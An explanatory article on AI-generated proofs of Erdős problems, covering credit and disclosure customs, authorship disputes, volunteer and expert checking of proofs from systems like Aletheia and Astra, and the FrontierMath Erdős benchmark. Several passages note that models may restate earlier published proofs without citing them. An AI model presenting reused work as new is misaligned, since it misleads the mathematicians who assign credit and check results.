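A notice below each thread tells users that they are responsible for their own comments, that nobody has verified the comments for correctness and that posts should be mathematical and on topic. It doesn't mention AI. The site's community has also written guidance on AI-generated proofs, which Tao recommended in February 2026 to people working on a different set of problems, but that guidance is about whether a proof is correct. The norms for credit are better described as customs, and one can see them in what people do:

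- **Name the model, its version and the person who ran it.** Bloom's page says that GPT-5.4 Pro solved Problem 1196, "prompted by Price". *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, a page about a problem from outside the Erdős catalogue, similarly says that Barreto and Price "first elicited" a solution using GPT-5.4 Pro.
- **Share the prompt or the whole chat.** Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reported that Price gave the model the problem "without other information". Anyone who opens the chat can see that he gave it instructions as well.
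- **Say what people contributed.** Wouter van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI", because the ideas were not his. He simplifies and generalises them.
- **Cite an earlier proof once someone finds it.** The credit for being first then goes to its author, as it did with Wirsing and Problem 897.
- **Credit searching and formalising separately.** Both have their own categories on the wiki, and Alexeev and colleagues name the AI systems that wrote their Lean proofs.

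The research group Epoch AI has also had difficulty classifying solutions as either human or AI. It used to mark a problem on its own list as solved by AI only if the AI had worked completely autonomously, and otherwise as solved by humans. In September 2026 it added a "human + AI" label, after several cases in which people had actively directed the AI but would probably not have succeeded without it.

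### What disclosure can miss

These customs depend on knowing where an idea came from, but a model may restate an earlier proof without citing it, as Feng and colleagues suspect happened with Problem 1089. Leiden University (2026) raised the same concern when it announced a declaration on AI and mathematics, asking how anyone can tell a new AI proof from a clever reworking of existing work. A shared chat can't rule out a reworking, and Price's instruction to stay off the internet could not remove what the model had already learned.

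There is some evidence that the AI proof of Problem 1196 did not come from an unacknowledged source. Lichtman had thought about the problem for seven years and consulted several specialists, so he would probably have heard of an earlier proof. Arb Research's ten runs also varied, which makes it less likely that the model was reproducing one text. Individual ideas are harder to trace than whole proofs, and in retrospect Tao could see hints of the method scattered through older work. Adamczewski and Bloom note that experts can need time and attention to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. For an obscure problem, perhaps nobody will make that effort, and a proof with an unacknowledged source could stay in the "AI alone" category for years.

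A solution described as "autonomous" may also depend on choices made by the person prompting the model. Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved. They learned to prompt it in a way that Barreto described to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". Price also developed a routine of giving a chatbot's solution to a fresh copy to check, repeating this until the result looked workable. The effort also varies widely. Problem 1196 took one prompt, while Problem 851 took more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning.

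None of these choices necessarily gives the model a mathematical idea, so a solution can still be autonomous in the sense used on the site. But they affect whether the model succeeds, so anyone who wants to know what it can do unaided needs to know about them. Jiang and colleagues recommend recording a history of human interventions instead of a single label, including who chose the problem, who supplied definitions or references, who selected among the attempts, who looked for earlier work, who wrote the explanation and who takes responsibility for the result.

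### Whose name goes on the paper?

Responsibility is also the usual argument against listing an AI as an author. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. The paper on Problem 1196 follows that rule, but Bloom's page still credits the model with the solution. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify such proofs himself, but his co-authors could.

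AI companies have handled authorship differently. OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem has a single author, "OpenAI". Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher there, said the whole company had achieved the result and it would be wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel", who had prompted the model and checked the proof. A company can take responsibility for an error, but readers can't learn from its name alone who checked the argument. Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author on mathematics papers, as Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Readers then know where the ideas came from, but not who will answer for mistakes.

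The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves authorship for people. Several mathematicians said they had not signed it because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* replies that the declaration's position is a political statement and was not meant as a deduction from a universal concept of an author.

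## Can volunteer checking keep up with AI proofs?

An AI system can write a plausible proof in minutes, but few people can judge it, and they need much longer. Volunteers in the threads managed to check short proofs such as the one for Problem 728. During 2026, AI proofs grew longer and AI companies began to publish them in batches. Lean and specialists working outside the threads then did more of the checking.

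### What it cost to check 700 answers

The best figures on how much work checking takes come from a study by Feng and colleagues. In one week of December 2025, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia attempted all 700 problems then marked open. Its AI verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary language, narrowed the results to 212 answers that might be correct. Human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

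| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a version of the problem Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Five of the 13 good answers pointed to a published solution. In four more, Aletheia had found a proof itself, but people later discovered an earlier one. Only the other four seemed new, and two of those settled just one part of a problem. The graders therefore judged about 50 answers for each new result, even after software had removed nearly 500. The team's experts thought none of the four would make a research paper on its own.

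The team spent the most effort checking whether a solution was already in print and whether it addressed the intended problem, more than it spent finding mathematical errors. At one stage it counted nine new solutions rather than four. The total fell when the team showed the results to outside experts and again when it published them, each time because of earlier literature. Aletheia often misread technical terms because it had not been given the definitions on Bloom's site. Including them in the prompt might have prevented many of the 50 off-target answers.

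Experts can also disagree about whether a proof is complete. One step in Aletheia's first proof for Problem 1051 appealed to "standard comparison theorems". Of the five mathematicians who graded the proof, four accepted this step and the fifth thought it too vague. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a proof from another run.

The threads have no staff to do this work. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background were posting more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI had proved, checked and written up. "No human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. An AI check is some evidence that a proof is correct, but Aletheia's answers had also passed one, and two thirds of those graded were wrong. Models have improved since December 2025, so that error rate may be out of date. Readers still have no quick way to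 tell whether a 200-page paper is worth their time.

Organised refereeing is also labour-intensive. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions are still unpublished. The organisers needed 30 expert referees for 39 proofs, with two or three reading each. They would have to repeat the refereeing for every new system.

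### The unit distance proof

OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem, announced on 20 May 2026, was the first major AI proof on an Erdős problem that experts had checked before it was made public. In a suitably scaled square grid of n points, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart is about n raised to a power slightly above 1, and that power approaches 1 as n grows. According to OpenAI's announcement, the prevailing belief since Erdős had been that such grids were essentially the best possible. OpenAI's model found sets of points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances, where ε is a fixed positive number, so the power does not approach 1 as n grows. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem before.

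The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Lijie Chen ran the internal model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. OpenAI also published a companion paper in which nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, gave a simplified and somewhat more general version of the argument. One of the nine, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

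Readers of the thread for this problem, number 90 in the catalogue, therefore had no part in establishing that the proof was correct. Bloom helped assess it, but as a co-author of the companion paper. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks of its becoming public. Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture is, roughly, that any finite set of numbers has far more pairwise sums or far more pairwise products than it has elements. The version for whole numbers stayed open.

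A Lean proof came later, and one is publicly available in plby's *Erdos90*. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the original proof took 18 pages and a formalisation took 1.2 million lines. The paper could cite a deep theorem, but Lean's library did not yet contain it, so the formalisation had to prove it from scratch. No volunteer could read that much code, but nobody needs to read every line because Lean's kernel checks the proof.

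### Nine statements out of 353

Also in May, another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, so Lean's kernel checked them. It could attempt only statements that contributors to the *Formal Conjectures* library had already written in Lean, and the library often has separate entries for the parts and variants of one problem.

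People then had to work out what the agent had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously settled four of them (26, 125, 152 and 846). It had settled only two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138, so both remained open.

Problem 741 depends on how one defines "density", the share of the whole numbers that a set takes up. The agent disproved one part of the problem for sets with an exact density and proved it for upper density, a measure that also works when the share never settles on one value. It left the lower-density version open. Bloom's site now marks the problem solved, but that status reflects a decision about the wording as well as a proof. The nine announced solutions therefore amount to four or five solved problems.

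### From ten results to 722 manuscripts

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an unreleased model called Astra, again with Lean proofs. The results settled Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. thezvi also quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

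Specialists can read ten results one by one, but on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 problems from all over mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) looked at the release four days later. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs came with 42%, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI had warned in its notes that results without a Lean proof might contain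 errors.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton expected that checking and digesting OpenAI's proofs would take months. He wrote that the problems included at least a dozen he cared about, and he thought the write-ups varied wildly in quality. He also objected that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three ways to reproduce a result: rebuilding the formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and reconstructing the argument independently. Anyone can try to rebuild the proofs for the October results that have Lean files. Outsiders could not rerun the process, because the model had not been released and only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. Reconstructing the arguments independently is the slow work that Wilton described.

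Many of the results concerned Erdős problems, including some of the hardest in Bloom's catalogue. The clearest evidence of how the site handled them is its database, where Willems recorded no change from open to solved between 1 and 17 October. The last such change before then was to Problem 547, on 18 September. So for at least eleven days after the release, none of OpenAI's proofs changed a problem's status there. The database does not record reasons, so Bloom may have been waiting for someone to read the proofs, or he may not have got to them. By 29 October, Epoch AI counted many of the October solutions on its own list of solved Erdős problems, and it sent readers to Bloom's problem pages for discussion.

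The database showed no acceleration in solved problems before October either. It recorded 52 problems as newly solved in the last three months of 2025 and 31 from July to September 2026, although the models were much stronger by then. The easy problems may have run out, or claims may have been arriving faster than anyone could assess them, and the totals are consistent with both.

### Who still does the checking?

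Some of the people best able to judge a proof have left the site's community. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2026 that Tao had withdrawn to get on with his work. He was an unusually versatile checker who had questioned van Doorn's argument for Problem 1102, vouched for the autonomy of the solution to 728 and helped to shorten the proof for 1196.

Noga Alon of Princeton University, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, no longer tries to solve them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he said. He still assessed the unit distance proof as one of the nine mathematicians, but that problem was famous, and a specialist has much less reason to read an AI's answer to an obscure one.

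AI companies are also hiring mathematicians. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, received the Fields Medal in July and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI. Alon thinks mathematicians join these companies partly for the pay and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is".

Van Doorn's experience has been happier. He used to struggle with problems alone in his room, and now people he met through the site invite him to work on their ideas. He says that current AI systems are clearly better at mathematics than he is, but that the proofs he writes after working through their answers are simpler, more general and easier to read. Rewriting proofs this way is useful to the threads, though it takes longer than generating another one.

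Tao's wiki was less successful at keeping its volunteers. In July and August, the database recorded 17 more problems as solved, but on 4 September the wiki's data still ended at 30 June. Readers could see that these problems had changed status but could not find out from the wiki what part AI had played.

### Why the threads cannot give a success rate

The threads contain many examples of AI solving problems, but readers can't tell from them how often AI succeeds. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao named four weaknesses in the public evidence about AI and open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom added a fifth, listed last in the table, and designed the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős to avoid all five.

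| Weakness | In the threads | In FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | People post successes and seldom mention failures | Fixed list of problems, with every result reported |
| Unknown cost | Posts often omit the number of attempts and the computing power | One attempt per problem, up to $300 and 72 hours |
| Human guidance | Prompts and conversations may be private | The model works alone in a published set-up |
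| Earlier work | The model may have learned a published solution | Only problems that were open in August 2026 |
| No comparison of models | People try different models on different problems | Every model attempts the same list |

Price and Barreto, for instance, gave GPT-5.2 whole batches of Erdős problems. Readers of their posts can see which proofs they thought worth sharing, but not how many problems they tried. The companies do give the number of problems tried (700, 353 and 4,000), but the three sets differ too much in difficulty to compare success rates.

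### The benchmark and its results

Bloom had criticised the use of his whole catalogue as a benchmark, partly because the problems vary widely in difficulty and importance. For FrontierMath Erdős he selected the problems he considered hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems, all stated in Lean, and the model must prove or disprove each one. A program called Comparator checks that the model has not altered the statement or added an axiom, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. The models have tools and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access.

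Epoch AI published the first scores on 1 September 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved Problem 74 for $218 and proved Problem 126 for $247. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, all scored 0%. At these rates, a solution costs about $10,000 in computing, including failed attempts.

Spending more helped somewhat. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra also solved Problems 1, 548 and 571, for a total of five. These experiments cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved Problem 74 in all six attempts, but 548 and 571 in only one of three, which shows that a single attempt can understate what a model can do.

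By 29 October, Epoch AI had listed 17 solved problems on the benchmark's page, many of them from OpenAI's October release. That count isn't comparable with Astra's score of two, because it includes solutions from any source at any cost. Still, the first results quickly became outdated, with a quarter of the list solved two months after a 3% score.

### What the benchmark leaves to readers

FrontierMath Erdős measures whether a model can find a proof and write it in Lean within a fixed budget. A model scores nothing if it finds a correct argument but cannot formalise it, which could easily happen with a proof like the one for unit distances. It also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, though mathematicians might value that highly.

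A score also doesn't show what is in the proof. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. For n = 4, the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has it, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

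The kernel could confirm this, but Bloom still had to work out why it was true. Astra's argument used matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and posted a detailed sketch on the problem's page. He also noticed that the proof does not show how large n must be before the sets appear, and thought a little more work could probably fix this.

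Readers can learn more from the argument for Problem 74 than from the theorem in Lean. The problem concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Suppose that any n of the points can be coloured with two colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour, after removing at most f(n) of the lines between them. Erdős and two co-authors suspected that the whole graph might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grows. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if f(n) grows slowly enough. The Lean theorem establishes only that some such f exists, but Adamczewski and Bloom think the argument works for f(n) of about log n / log log n.

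They also compared Astra's repeated solutions. On a first look, the six disproofs of Problem 74 seemed to contain three different arguments, while the two disproofs of Problem 1 were essentially the same. They call such judgements subjective and expect that forming a proper opinion will take time. Bloom's expositions of the five solutions are on the site's problem pages, where anyone can respond in the threads. He and Adamczewski describe these expositions as placeholders until human experts write full papers.
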